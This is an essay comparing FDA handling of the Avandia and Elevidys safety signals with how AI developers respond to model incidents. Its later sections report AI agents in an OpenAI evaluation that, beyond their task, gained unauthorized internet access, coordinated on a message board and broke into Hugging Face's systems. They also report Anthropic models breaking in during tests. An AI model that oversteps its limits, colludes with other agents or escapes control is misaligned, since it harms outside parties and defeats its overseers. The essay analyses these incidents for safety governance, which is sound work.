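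The FDA also required GSK to run TIDE, a trial comparing the heart safety of Avandia and Actos. In 2008 the agency proposed a numerical limit on cardiovascular risk for new diabetes drugs. Before approval, a company would have to show that the top of the 95% confidence interval for that risk was no higher than 1.8 times the risk with comparison treatments. After approval, the limit would fall to 1.3 times.

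### The US restriction and the European suspension

RECORD, which finished in 2009, assigned 4,447 patients to Avandia or standard drugs and followed them for an average of five and a half years. In each group, 14.5% died of cardiovascular causes or went to the hospital for them. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly these events occurred in the two groups, was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). For heart attacks alone, it was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*.

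However, RECORD was an open-label trial, so patients and their doctors knew who was taking Avandia. The experts who classified the heart problems did not know, but they could classify only the cases they received. Thomas Marciniak, a medical officer at the FDA, reviewed 549 patient files and told Cohen that he had found 70 serious problems in them, which favored Avandia by four to one. He calculated that about 15 more heart attacks in the Avandia group would have made the increase statistically significant. Most of the files he chose had already caused disputes, so they were probably worse than average. GSK replied that an FDA inspection had found no systemic problem.

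In July 2010 the FDA consulted its advisers again. They voted 18 to 6 that there was significant cause for concern compared with older types of diabetes drug, and 21 to 3 compared with Actos. They were much less united on what the FDA should do:

| Option | Votes |
|---|---|
| Keep selling Avandia with no change to the label | 3 |
| Add the new concerns to the label | 7 |
| Strengthen the warnings and limit access | 10 |
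| Withdraw it | 12 |

Withdrawal got the most votes, but 20 of the 32 voters wanted to keep the drug on sale. Twenty-two wanted to restrict access or withdraw it. The FDA could have cited this vote to justify almost any decision except leaving things unchanged.

On September 23, 2010, the FDA restricted Avandia, and the European Medicines Agency (2010) recommended suspending it. New American patients could get the drug only if other medicines had failed to control their blood sugar and they and their doctors had decided against Actos for medical reasons. Existing patients could continue if the drug seemed to help them and they acknowledged the risk. Pink Sheet's *Anatomy Of The Avandia Decision* (2010) describes this as Woodcock's compromise between her two offices, which still disagreed.

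The two regulators had largely the same evidence and interpreted it similarly. Woodcock wrote in a memo that the evidence of harm was "not robust or consistent" but that nothing reliable refuted it, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve*. Margaret Hamburg, by then the FDA's commissioner, said the regulators had reached similar conclusions about safety but acted differently because they had different legal powers. Since 2007 the FDA had been able to require doctors to document each patient's eligibility for a risky drug. Europe relied more on drug labels, which doctors didn't always follow. In British records, roughly 8% of patients on Avandia had a heart condition that should have ruled it out.

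The regulators' different powers explain only part of why their decisions differed. In *Regulatory Action on Rosiglitazone* (2010), Woodcock, Hamburg and a colleague argued that a few patients with severe diabetes might still need Avandia because they could not or would not take Actos, which was being investigated for a possible link to bladder cancer. The European regulators could not identify any group of patients for whom Avandia's benefits outweighed its risks. If they were right, a better way of restricting the drug would not have helped, because no group of patients should have been taking it.

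Pouwels and van Grootheest think the evidence had hardly become clearer since 2007. In March 2010 the European agency had even concluded that Avandia's authorization should be renewed. But in their view, regulators could no longer wait for better data, because RECORD was over and the FDA had put TIDE on hold in July.

The FDA permanently ended TIDE in September, although its advisers had voted to continue it. The agency reasoned that researchers would have to tell volunteers that Avandia might be more dangerous than Actos and that volunteers would be unlikely to receive Avandia outside the trial. That is a serious ethical objection, but ending TIDE meant giving up the trial most likely to show whether the FDA's restrictions were necessary.

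### The re-reading of RECORD

On the day it restricted Avandia, the FDA also ordered GSK to have independent experts re-examine the RECORD trial patient by patient. Woodcock had said "we can't rely on those results", according to MDedge. The Duke Clinical Research Institute did the review and, like the original trial, found no significant difference between Avandia and standard drugs in heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths.

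Most of the FDA's advisers voted in June 2013 to loosen or end the restrictions, and the agency agreed that November. It said its concern was "considerably reduced" and that the data "do not confirm the signal" from 2007, as quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). Patients and doctors no longer had to enroll in a special program, and ordinary pharmacies could sell the drug again. The FDA kept a training requirement for prescribers, although the staff reviewers it polled favored dropping the whole program, according to Citeline's *FDA Polled Review Staff On Avandia REMS Changes*.

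People who think the alarm was false can point out that RECORD was designed to measure heart safety, while most of the trials in the meta-analysis were not. The original signal also depended on the choice of statistical method. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant when researchers reanalyzed the data with other, arguably more appropriate methods.

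Critics of the reversal argued that RECORD was too weak to clear Avandia. Its confidence interval for heart attacks ran from a 20% reduction to a 63% increase, which included the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had reported. Duke could reclassify recorded cases but could not fully correct for heart attacks that doctors had never recorded. Marciniak still considered the data completely unreliable. His managers disputed his reviews in a memo, but NEJM reported before the June meeting that all sides agreed an open-label trial could never give definitive assurance. Nissen called the FDA's reversal "regulatory hubris" in the title of a 2013 article.

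The second view seems closer to the truth. RECORD made a large danger less likely but did not rule out a moderate one, so "not confirmed" fairly describes the remaining danger. This also means the 2007 warning was not a mistake. A label warning does not require proof, and this one included a statement that the evidence was inconclusive. The 2010 restrictions are harder to defend in hindsight, but the FDA had at least ordered the review that led it to lift them.

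Pouwels and van Grootheest observed in 2012 that if the FDA's safety office had had the authority to withdraw drugs, Avandia would have left the American market in 2007. They were arguing for separating safety monitoring from approval. A year later, their example looked more like a warning about giving the most cautious office the final decision, since the FDA would have withdrawn a useful drug over a risk it later failed to confirm.

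### Financial ties and published opinions

Many of the experts who argued about Avandia in medical journals had financial ties to drug companies. Wang, McCoy and colleagues (2010), in *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone*, tested whether those ties correlated with the experts' opinions. They collected 202 articles that cited either the 2007 meta-analysis or RECORD's interim results and commented on the risk of heart attacks. Two reviewers who did not know about the authors' finances rated each article as favorable to Avandia, neutral or unfavorable. The researchers looked for ties in the articles' disclosures, in the authors' other publications and on the internet.

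They counted each first author once, which left 180 people:

| View of Avandia's heart attack risk | Authors | With ties to GSK | With ties to any drug company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable (no increased risk) | 31 | 27 (87%) | 29 (94%) |
| Unfavorable (increased risk) | 65 | 13 (20%) | 18 (28%) |

The other 84 authors were neutral. Favorable authors were 3.38 times as likely as unfavorable ones to have a tie to some drug company (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 5.06). The pattern held when the researchers looked only at opinion pieces or only at articles mainly about the controversy. Of the 90 articles by authors with ties, 21 did not disclose the ties, and three of those 21 included a statement that there were none.

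The study can't show that money changed anyone's mind, because GSK may have hired experts who already liked its drug. Medical specialty could also explain part of the pattern. Diabetes specialists are more likely than cardiologists to work with the makers of diabetes drugs, and they may worry more about blood sugar than about heart attacks. Wang and colleagues also couldn't measure how much money each author received.

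Authors who favored Avandia were also more likely to have ties to the makers of its competitor, Actos, which is surprising if experts simply support whoever pays them. The likely explanation is that most authors with ties to those companies also had ties to GSK. But competitors' money may have mattered too, since 25 of the 29 articles that strongly recommended Actos over Avandia had authors with ties to a company that sold Actos.

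Wang and colleagues did not assess which authors were right about Avandia. The FDA's 2013 judgment implied that the favorable authors, nearly all of whom had financial ties, had been closer to the truth than those who warned of heart attacks.

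## Elevidys: deaths, a refused request and a narrower label in 2025

The FDA restricted Avandia more than three years after two outside researchers published their warning, but it moved much faster with Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Elevidys had a boxed warning and a narrower approved use eight months after its maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, announced the first death from liver failure. During those months, Sarepta refused an FDA request to stop all shipments, agreed three days later, and got the FDA's approval to resume most of them a week after that.

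Duchenne is a genetic disease, mostly affecting boys, in which the body lacks a working form of dystrophin, a protein that helps keep muscle cells intact. Most patients lose the ability to walk by their early teens, and the disease is eventually fatal. Elevidys uses a modified virus to deliver a gene for a version of dystrophin about a third of the normal size. Patients receive it in a single infusion, so a halt protects only those who haven't had it yet, whereas Vioxx and Avandia patients could stop taking their drugs when a danger appeared.

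### Approval over the reviewers' objections

The FDA first approved Elevidys in June 2023 for four- and five-year-olds who could walk. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a treatment on early evidence while it runs a trial to confirm the benefit. The early evidence was that patients' muscles produced the shortened protein. The FDA's reviewers doubted that this was enough to predict a benefit, but Peter Marks, then head of the FDA center that regulates gene therapies, overruled them.

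A larger trial, EMBARK, then missed its main goal. It compared Elevidys with a placebo in 125 boys aged four to seven. After a year, the treated boys had improved by only 0.65 points more on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they could get up from the floor. Marks gave weight to those measures and overruled the reviewers again. In June 2024 the FDA granted traditional approval for patients aged four and older who can walk, and accelerated approval for those who can't, a sequence that NeurologyLive (2025) also describes. (An FDA announcement in July 2025 dated the approval for patients who can't walk to 2023, apparently by mistake.)

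This history affected how people interpreted the deaths. Many families would accept a small risk of death from Elevidys if it slows a fatal disease, but even a few deaths are hard to justify if the reviewers were right to doubt the benefit.

By July 2025 Marks had left the FDA. His successor, Vinay Prasad, had publicly criticized the approval before joining the agency. With Avandia, one concern had been that officials had a reason to defend the original decision. Prasad had no such reason, but he did have his own published opinion to defend.

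### Three deaths from liver failure

On March 18, 2025, Sarepta (2025) told families that a young man had died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. The company called this "not a new safety signal" because the label already warned of liver injury. It also said the patient's doctor thought a recent viral infection might have contributed. More than 800 people had received the therapy by then. Sarepta's shares fell more than 25% in premarket trading after the news, according to Roy (2025), in *Sarepta says patient dies after treatment with gene therapy*.

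The death was weak evidence by itself, but Sarepta conceded that nobody had previously reported liver injury this severe with Elevidys. That was new information for any family deciding on treatment. The FDA (2025) listed deaths from liver damage among the potential safety signals for January to March.

Sarepta announced a second death on June 15. Two deaths among just over 900 patients is about one in 450, but both were patients who couldn't walk, and the rate in that group was higher. This time the company immediately suspended shipments for patients who can't walk and paused ENVISION, the trial meant to confirm the benefit for them. It also proposed giving them sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The FDA agreed with the trial pause but had not ordered it.

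The third patient, a 51-year-old man with limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, was in a trial of SRP-9004, another Sarepta gene therapy, and never received Elevidys. Sarepta reported his liver failure to the FDA on June 20 and his death on July 3, but the public learned of it only in mid-July.

| Patient | Treatment | Able to walk? | When the death became public | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager | Elevidys | No | March 18 | Liver failure |
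| Boy | Elevidys | No | June 15 | Liver failure |
| Man, 51 | SRP-9004 | No | Mid-July | Liver failure |
| Boy, 8, in Brazil | Elevidys | Yes | Late July | Unrelated to Elevidys, according to the FDA |

### The request of July 18

On Friday, July 18, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The agency had known of the third death for 15 days and did not explain the timing in its announcement. The news coverage that week may have contributed.

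Sarepta says it first heard about the request from the media, and that the FDA made it "informally" that afternoon. The company refused the same evening. It had already stopped supplying patients who can't walk, so the request affected only those who can. Sarepta said it saw no new or changed safety signal in that group. Its *Duchenne Community Letter* (2025) told families that the choice should remain with them and their doctors. WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025) called the refusal "highly unusual".

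Sarepta was right that nobody who could walk was known to have died of liver failure, but this was weaker reassurance than it sounds. When none of a group of patients has suffered a harm, statisticians estimate that the true risk could still be as high as about three divided by the size of the group. Almost 1,000 people had received Elevidys by July. If, for example, 800 of them could walk, the upper limit would be:

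3 ÷ 800 = 0.375%, or about 1 in 270

So the data could neither rule out nor establish a risk of death as high as the one that had already caused alarm. They would have supported the FDA's request under a standard that required ruling out such a risk, but Sarepta's refusal under one that required showing it existed.

On Monday, July 21, Sarepta announced that it would pause all US shipments from the close of business the next day.

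### What the FDA could order

On July 18 the FDA also halted Sarepta's limb-girdle trials, without needing the company's consent, because it judged that participants faced "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". It can stop a trial of an experimental therapy the same day on that finding, but to withdraw an approved product it has to overturn its own approval.

| What the FDA wanted | How it proceeded | Did it need Sarepta's consent? |
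|---|---|---|
| A stop to the limb-girdle trials | Ordered a clinical hold on July 18 | No |
| A stop to all Elevidys shipments | Asked on July 18 | Yes, unless it suspended the license |
| A boxed warning | Asked in July, later sent a formal letter, approved the new label in November | No, but Sarepta agreed |
| No further use in patients who can't walk | Told Sarepta in July, changed the label in November | No, but Sarepta cooperated |
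| A new safety study | Required it in November | No |

The FDA did have a way to force a halt. Elevidys is a biological product, and FDA regulations allow the commissioner, not just the health secretary, to suspend a biologic's license if there are grounds for revoking it and a danger to health. But the FDA would have had to offer Sarepta a hearing, and its evidence for halting treatment of patients who can walk would have come from patients who can't. It had a stronger case for halting treatment of patients who can't walk, because the accelerated approval for them depended on a confirmatory trial that Sarepta had paused.

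Doug Ingram, Sarepta's chief executive at the time, said the company gave way because it "became obvious" that keeping a productive relationship with the FDA required the pause. Sarepta needed the agency to approve a new Elevidys label, let the limb-girdle trials restart and accept a plan for using sirolimus. It also depended on the FDA for its older Duchenne drugs, some of which still had only accelerated approval. That November, Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs* reported that the company wanted full approval for two of them even though their confirmatory trial had missed its goal.

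Investors and hospitals could also put pressure on Sarepta over its refusal. AP's *Sarepta shares slide again as drugmaker bows to FDA pressure* reported that the refusal had alarmed investors and analysts. Hospitals could decline to give the infusion even if Sarepta kept shipping it, and Particle.news' *Sarepta Temporarily Halts Elevidys Shipments Under FDA Request* reported that Children's Hospital Los Angeles and other centers suspended treatment.

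The FDA therefore got its halt in four days, probably much sooner than it would have through a contested legal process. But an informal request doesn't require the agency to make a formal finding or set a standard for ending the halt. A company that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator may also comply even when the evidence is weak.

### A death on a different product

The FDA and Sarepta disagreed most clearly about whether the death in the SRP-9004 trial was relevant to Elevidys. Both therapies use the same carrier virus, AAVrh74, to deliver different genes. Muscular Dystrophy News' *Sarepta voluntarily halts Elevidys shipments in US after FDA request* notes that immune reactions to the carrier are thought to be a major cause of liver damage from such therapies. If so, a death from liver failure after SRP-9004 is evidence about the danger of Elevidys.

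Sarepta replied that SRP-9004 treats a different disease, uses a different dose and is made by a different process. The dose could matter a lot, because more virus can provoke a stronger reaction. But Sarepta did not say in its statement which therapy used the higher dose. If the man had received less virus than Elevidys patients do, his death would be more worrying for them.

Sarepta's earlier statements also supported the FDA's inference. In June it had called raised liver enzymes, a sign of liver damage, a known effect of all therapies that use this type of virus, and said an immune response was the likely cause. The company also held a "platform technology designation" for AAVrh74, a status for technology that can be used in more than one drug without reducing safety. Because Sarepta benefited from treating its products as similar, it couldn't easily dismiss a death on one as irrelevant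 to the others. AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025) reports that the FDA revoked the designation on July 18, a month after granting it.

The third death strengthened the case that the carrier can cause fatal liver failure, but it was much weaker evidence that the danger extended to patients who can walk, because the man who died could not. It therefore did not justify everything the FDA asked for. OpenAI faced a comparable question about Astra, which belonged to the same family as a model involved in the July 2026 incident.

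### The reversal of July 28

On July 25 the FDA announced that it was investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys. His doctor had judged the death unrelated to the treatment, according to Roche, which sells Elevidys outside the United States. Sarepta had entered the case in the FDA's report database on June 18. Because the boy could walk, Sarepta would have lost its main argument for continuing shipments if Elevidys had killed him.

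Three days later the FDA concluded that the death was unrelated to Elevidys and recommended that Sarepta resume treating patients who can walk. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* called the decision "a head-scratcher from a scientific perspective", because the FDA had said nothing new about the three deaths that had prompted its request.

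That criticism seems fair. Clearing Elevidys of the boy's death removed one new worry but did not change the evidence from July 18. If that evidence justified stopping shipments to patients who can walk, it still did ten days later. The FDA's best defense is that it wanted a short pause to check for deaths in this group and found none caused by Elevidys, but it did not describe the request that way at the time.

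Families had pushed hard for access because boys with Duchenne lose muscle while they wait, and a boy who stops walking may no longer qualify for treatment. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025) described the days around the halt as "unsettling" for the community. In its July 28 announcement, the FDA promised to keep listening to patients. Fierce Pharma thought patients' opposition had influenced the reversal, and noted that patient advocates had played a key role in the original approvals. But families were also concerned about safety. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Death of Elevidys Patient Rattles Duchenne Community* (2025) reported worry and uncertainty among them after the first death.

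Prasad was also under political pressure. He left the FDA on July 29, the day after the reversal, following public attacks by the right-wing activist Laura Loomer and other conservatives. He returned in August. Loomer attacked him largely over his past political views, so the timing does not prove that politics decided the Elevidys case. Investors seem to have seen him as a threat to the industry, since BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy* lists a story about gene therapy makers rallying on news of his exit.

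### The new label and the search for a safer treatment

On November 14, 2025, the FDA approved a new label that added a boxed warning about fatal liver failure and removed approval for patients who can't walk. Under the label, patients should have weekly liver tests for at least three months and stay near a suitable hospital for at least two months. The FDA also required Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year, with regular liver tests.

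Sarepta said it had started the label change itself after a patient died, while the FDA emphasized its formal letter requiring a change. Both accounts can be true, since Sarepta had said in March that it would update the label. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Approves New Safety Warning and Revised Indication for ELEVIDYS* (2025) reports that the company agreed in July to an FDA request for the boxed warning. The warning took another four months to reach the label. As late as July 25, the safety summary in Sarepta's press releases mentioned serious liver injury but no deaths.

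Sarepta is now trying to regain approval for Elevidys in patients who can't walk. The FDA allowed it to begin testing the drug with sirolimus in these patients, and Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Announces Initiation of Screening and Enrollment for ENDEAVOR Cohort 8* (2026) put the number of participants at about 25. The trial may show whether sirolimus reduces ordinary liver injury, but it is too small to show that the treatment is safe. Even if all 25 participants survive, the risk of death could be above 10%.

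The evidence that Elevidys benefits patients who can walk has grown, though it is still open to dispute. In January 2026 Sarepta reported that boys treated at the start of the EMBARK trial were doing significantly better after three years than untreated patients from outside the trial, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Shares Topline Three-Year EMBARK Data for ELEVIDYS in Ambulatory Duchenne Patients* (2026). But the trial had no untreated group of its own by then, because the placebo group had received Elevidys after the first year.

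Sarepta's business has not recovered. Sarepta (2026) reported $98.1 million in Elevidys sales for the second quarter of 2026, and its total revenue was 34% lower than a year earlier. The company blamed the drop mainly on the narrower label, but the deaths may also have discouraged families who still qualified. Ingram retired in July 2026, after the company had lost most of its market value in two years (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*). In August, Sarepta expected to finish enrolling patients in the sirolimus trial by the end of the year and to have results from the whole group in early 2027.

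## What the cases share and where they differ

The Elevidys label received a boxed warning eight months after the first death became public. OpenAI moved much faster than that drug process with Astra, going from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days, from August 7 to September 1, 2026. It has been slower in the most serious AI case, the Hugging Face intrusion. More than four months after disclosing the intrusion, OpenAI has still not published a tier for the research model behind most of it.

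### The same five dates for each case

In the table below, the first warning is the earliest evidence that a company had and could have understood. Recognition is the point when people with the power to act treated that evidence as a possible danger. The table excludes the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute because it was about the wording of a framework, not an incident.

| Case | First warning | Recognition | Public disclosure | Interim measure | Formal decision |
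|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Tests before release | By May 2025 | May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Left open at release |
| Espionage using Claude Code | September 2025 | September 2025 | November 2025 | Anthropic disrupted the campaign | None, as it had no tier for hacking |
| OpenAI's research model | May 26, 2026 (staff observation), June 27 (alert) | July 19–20 | July 21 | Evaluations stopped from July 19, all use of the model on July 25 | None published |
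| Anthropic's break-ins during tests | January 2026 | Late July 2026 | July 30 | Pause in cyber evaluations and some training | August 14 (misalignment rating only) |
| Astra | Early August 2026 | August 6 | August 7 | August 7 | September 1 |
| Vioxx | March 2000 | February 2001 | 2000 | Label change, April 2002 | Withdrawal, September 30, 2004 |
| Avandia | September 2005 | October 2005 | May 21, 2007 (US) | Safety alert, May 21, 2007 | Boxed warning, November 2007 |
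| Elevidys | By March 18, 2025 | June 2025 | March 18, 2025 | Partial halt, June 15 | New label, November 14 |

In the AI incidents of 2026, most of the delay came before anyone in authority understood what had happened. The whole attack on Hugging Face took place in the 22 days between OpenAI's alert on June 27 and its alarm on July 19. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on the day of the alarm and stopped all use of the research model within six days. Anthropic also missed its break-ins for months, but it published the first three soon after finding them.

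In the Vioxx and Avandia cases, the companies and the FDA saw worrying numbers early and spent most of the time disagreeing about how to interpret them. The deadlines Congress introduced in 2007 can shorten such disagreements, but they would not have helped OpenAI in June 2026, when its staff had not yet recognized the danger.

All these intervals depend heavily on where one starts counting. OpenAI lists several earlier traces of the agents' behavior in its technical report, and each gives a different delay:

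| Starting event | Days until the alarm of July 19 |
|---|---|
| April 20: agents write their first file to the package service | 90 |
| May 12: an agent first asks other agents for help | 68 |
| May 26: a team sees the message board and unauthorized internet access | 54 |
| June 27: a monitoring tool flags suspicious scanning | 22 |
| July 5: responders find that someone has taken over the package service | 14 |

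May 26 is a reasonable starting point for judging OpenAI as a whole, since its staff saw agents break a rule that day. June 27 is a better starting point for judging the people who could have stopped the evaluation. Starting on April 20 would be unfair, because a stray file looked alarming only in hindsight.

The end date is also open to dispute. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI instead says that its own alarm alerted it and that it contacted Hugging Face. Either way, Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, dates the detection to earlier that week, which was at least three days before OpenAI's alarm.

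The comparison between Vioxx and Avandia also depends on the starting point. Avandia's boxed warning came 26 months after GSK had its own worrying result in September 2005, compared with 25 months from Merck's trial result to the Vioxx label change. GSK can fairly object that this early result was not statistically significant. The Avandia warning looks much faster if the count begins when Nissen and Wolski published their meta-analysis.

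A slow formal decision does less harm if strong interim measures are already in force. OpenAI restricted work on Astra from August 7, so the wait until September for a final rating left few people worse off. Vioxx patients had no such protection for 25 months.

### Delays across hundreds of drugs

Vioxx, Avandia and Elevidys are famous because something went wrong, so they may not be typical. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser et al., 2002) covers 548 drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. Of these, 56 later received a new boxed warning or left the market. Half of these changes came within seven years of a drug's introduction, and half of the withdrawals came within two years.

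*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) used a broader definition of a safety problem that included FDA safety announcements. It found that 71 of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 had at least one such event, with a median time from approval to the first event of 4.2 years. Problems serious enough for withdrawal are much rarer. *How safe are new drugs?*, a Canadian study, found that 22 of 528 drugs approved from 1990 to 2009 were later withdrawn, 19 of them for safety reasons.

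The Lasser and Downing studies measure from approval, so their figures combine the time taken to discover a problem with the time taken to act on it. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, separated the two. They searched regulators' databases, textbooks and medical journals for drugs withdrawn anywhere in the world, then looked for the first published report of the side effect that led to each withdrawal.

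| Median interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the side effect | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

(The first two medians don't add up to the third because different drugs lie in the middle of each list.)

For drugs launched after 1960, the middle half of the delays between report and withdrawal ran from zero to eight years. Merck withdrew Vioxx four and a half years after it had the VIGOR results, slower than the median but not unusual. Onakpoya and colleagues also found that doctors now report side effects sooner after launch, but that withdrawals had not sped up to match. Better detection may not help much if nobody has to act on the findings.

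These figures cover only the study's 462 drugs, all of which were eventually withdrawn. They exclude drugs that caused a scare and turned out to be safe, so they can't be used to estimate how often a quick withdrawal would have been a mistake.

Meera Dhodapkar and colleagues at Yale came closer to answering that question by examining 603 potential signals that the FDA reported from 2008 to 2019. Physician's Weekly (2022) reports that the FDA had resolved 68.5% of them by December 2021, and that 78% of the resolved signals led to regulatory action. So about 322 of the 603 signals, or 53%, led to action. About 190 were still open, although even the newest had been on the list for about two years.

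So the FDA judges most signals on its list to be more than false alarms. But the agency chose which signals to list and then decided which ones deserved action, so the 78% doesn't independently measure how often it was right. No comparable count exists for AI incidents, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there have been or how many should have changed a tier.

### What one event can prove

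A drug safety signal justifies an investigation but is not enough to support a conclusion, and most early signals are dropped. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* describes a pilot project in which researchers found about 500 statistical signals in British medical records and closed more than 400 of them at the first check. The signals that the FDA lists have already been heavily filtered, which helps explain why so many lead to action.

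A few early reports have been very important. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes a letter to *The Lancet* in which William McBride asked whether other doctors had seen limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. Another doctor, Sutherland, described three newborns who turned gray after injections of the antibiotic chloramphenicol, and hoped that other doctors would publish their observations. Researchers confirmed the danger of chloramphenicol within the year by comparing treated babies with others.

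Regulators have often acted without such a comparison. Onakpoya and colleagues found that case reports were the best evidence available for 71% of the drug withdrawals they studied, while randomized trials supported only 6%. The first share fell over time, to 35% for drugs launched from 2000 to 2008, though that group contained only 26 drugs. Decisions to withdraw drugs have therefore often relied on much weaker evidence than the long dispute over Vioxx might suggest.

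One clear AI intrusion can prove that a model is able to break into a well-defended company. Nobody doubts who ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, whereas something other than the drug may have caused a patient's liver failure.

The intrusion, though, proved an ability only under particular conditions. Safeguards were missing, credentials had leaked, and OpenAI allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy. The intrusion doesn't show what the research model could do to a power company, or what one agent could do alone.

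OpenAI's account of the tasks helps to separate what the model could do from what made it attack. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. That is 22% of the tasks, but they made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved:

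(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", caused partly by these impossible tasks. If OpenAI removes such tasks from its evaluations, there will probably be fewer unprompted attacks. But this explanation does little to justify a lower tier, because the tier depends on what the model is able to do.

Evidence about a model's inclinations is much more like evidence about side effects, because what matters is how often something happens. Anthropic's first three break-ins amount to about one per 47,000 test runs, compared with about one per 12 runs in AISI's exercise, which deliberately gave the models internet access. Nobody can calculate a similar rate for the 80 or more losses of control that California attributes to OpenAI, because the number of tests isn't public.

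It is also hard to calculate a rate from the 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack. They read one another's messages on a shared board, and OpenAI quotes an agent that had doubts about the attack but went ahead after another agent wrote "GO". Other agents saw the same board and refused to take part. The attack was closer to one incident than to 700 independent ones, whereas one patient's heart attack doesn't usually cause another's.

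### How likely a higher tier has to be

Since an incident rarely settles a model's tier, someone has to decide how much doubt is enough. Suppose *p* is the chance that a higher tier is warranted, *C* is the cost of a false alarm, and *L* is the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that the higher tier would have prevented. Raising the tier has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the developer may be restricting a model that didn't need it. Leaving the tier alone has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Raising it is better when:

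*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should raise the tier once the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%.

One can also work backward from a standard of proof to the costs it assumes. OpenAI attaches no percentages to its wording, so the ones here are only examples:

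| Chance required | Closest wording | Relative costs that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | "Cannot rule out" | A miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm |
| 50% | More likely than not | Both are equally costly |
| 90% | "Meets" | A false alarm is nine times as costly as a miss |

The last row is hard to accept for the Critical tier, which is meant to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. A developer that does nothing until it is 90% sure acts as if an unnecessary restriction were worse than missing a danger of that size.

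There are good reasons to use both standards, however, and it would be a mistake to wait for "meets" before doing anything. Monitoring a model and cutting off its internet access are much less disruptive than canceling it, so they make sense at a much lower probability that it has crossed the threshold. A short pause is also less disruptive than a permanent one and gives the developer time to learn more. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra.

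The rule also helps explain why an incident can justify action without proving which tier the model belongs in. Suppose a company's experts think there is a 2% chance that a model is Critical. The model then does something ten times as likely from a Critical model as from a weaker one. The odds that it is Critical rise from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 17%. That is above 5% but below 90%, so the company should restrict the model but not yet announce that it meets the threshold.

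People who accept all of this can still disagree about *L*, because it depends on the chance that a missed danger leads to a disaster, which nobody has measured. Suppose an unnecessary restriction costs $1 billion and a disaster costs $200 billion.

| Chance that a miss leads to the disaster | Expected cost of a miss | Raise the tier when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $20 billion | 5% |
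| 1 in 100 | $2 billion | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 million | 83% |

Two careful people could agree about everything in an incident report and still want opposite decisions, because one thinks a disaster follows one in ten near misses and the other thinks it follows one in a thousand. A more detailed report might not reduce their disagreement.

They can disagree about *C* as well. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays" from securing its research after the intrusion. A higher tier may also slow defenders who would have used the model to find and fix flaws. A regulator should count the harm to defenders, but it might give much less weight to a company's lost sales if customers buy from a competitor instead.

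The developer and the public may reach different answers from the same figures because a false alarm mostly hurts the developer, while a miss can hurt people who never used its products. If the harm from a false alarm (*C*) is 1 and the harm from a miss (*L*) is 20, society should act when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold reaches 5%. A developer that expects to bear only a tenth of the harm from a miss would put *L* at 2 and wait until 33%, so it could act too late even if it were completely honest about the evidence.

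But a low threshold leads to many unnecessary restrictions. If a developer restricts 20 models that each have a 5% chance of deserving it, it will probably be wrong about 19 of them. Staff and customers may then stop taking its warnings seriously, much as doctors may stop reading a label that is too long. This problem is easy to miss when one considers each decision separately, and it is a reason to make early restrictions minimally disruptive and reversible.

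### Who judged the evidence and who paid them

Because the two costs fall on different people, it matters who makes the decision.

| Case | Collected the evidence | Interpreted it | Decided | Paid the deciders | Could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model | OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Redwood | OpenAI, with METR and Redwood on behavior only | OpenAI, if anyone did | OpenAI | No outsider, though the board could step in |
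| Astra | OpenAI and outside testers | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | No outsider, though the board could step in |
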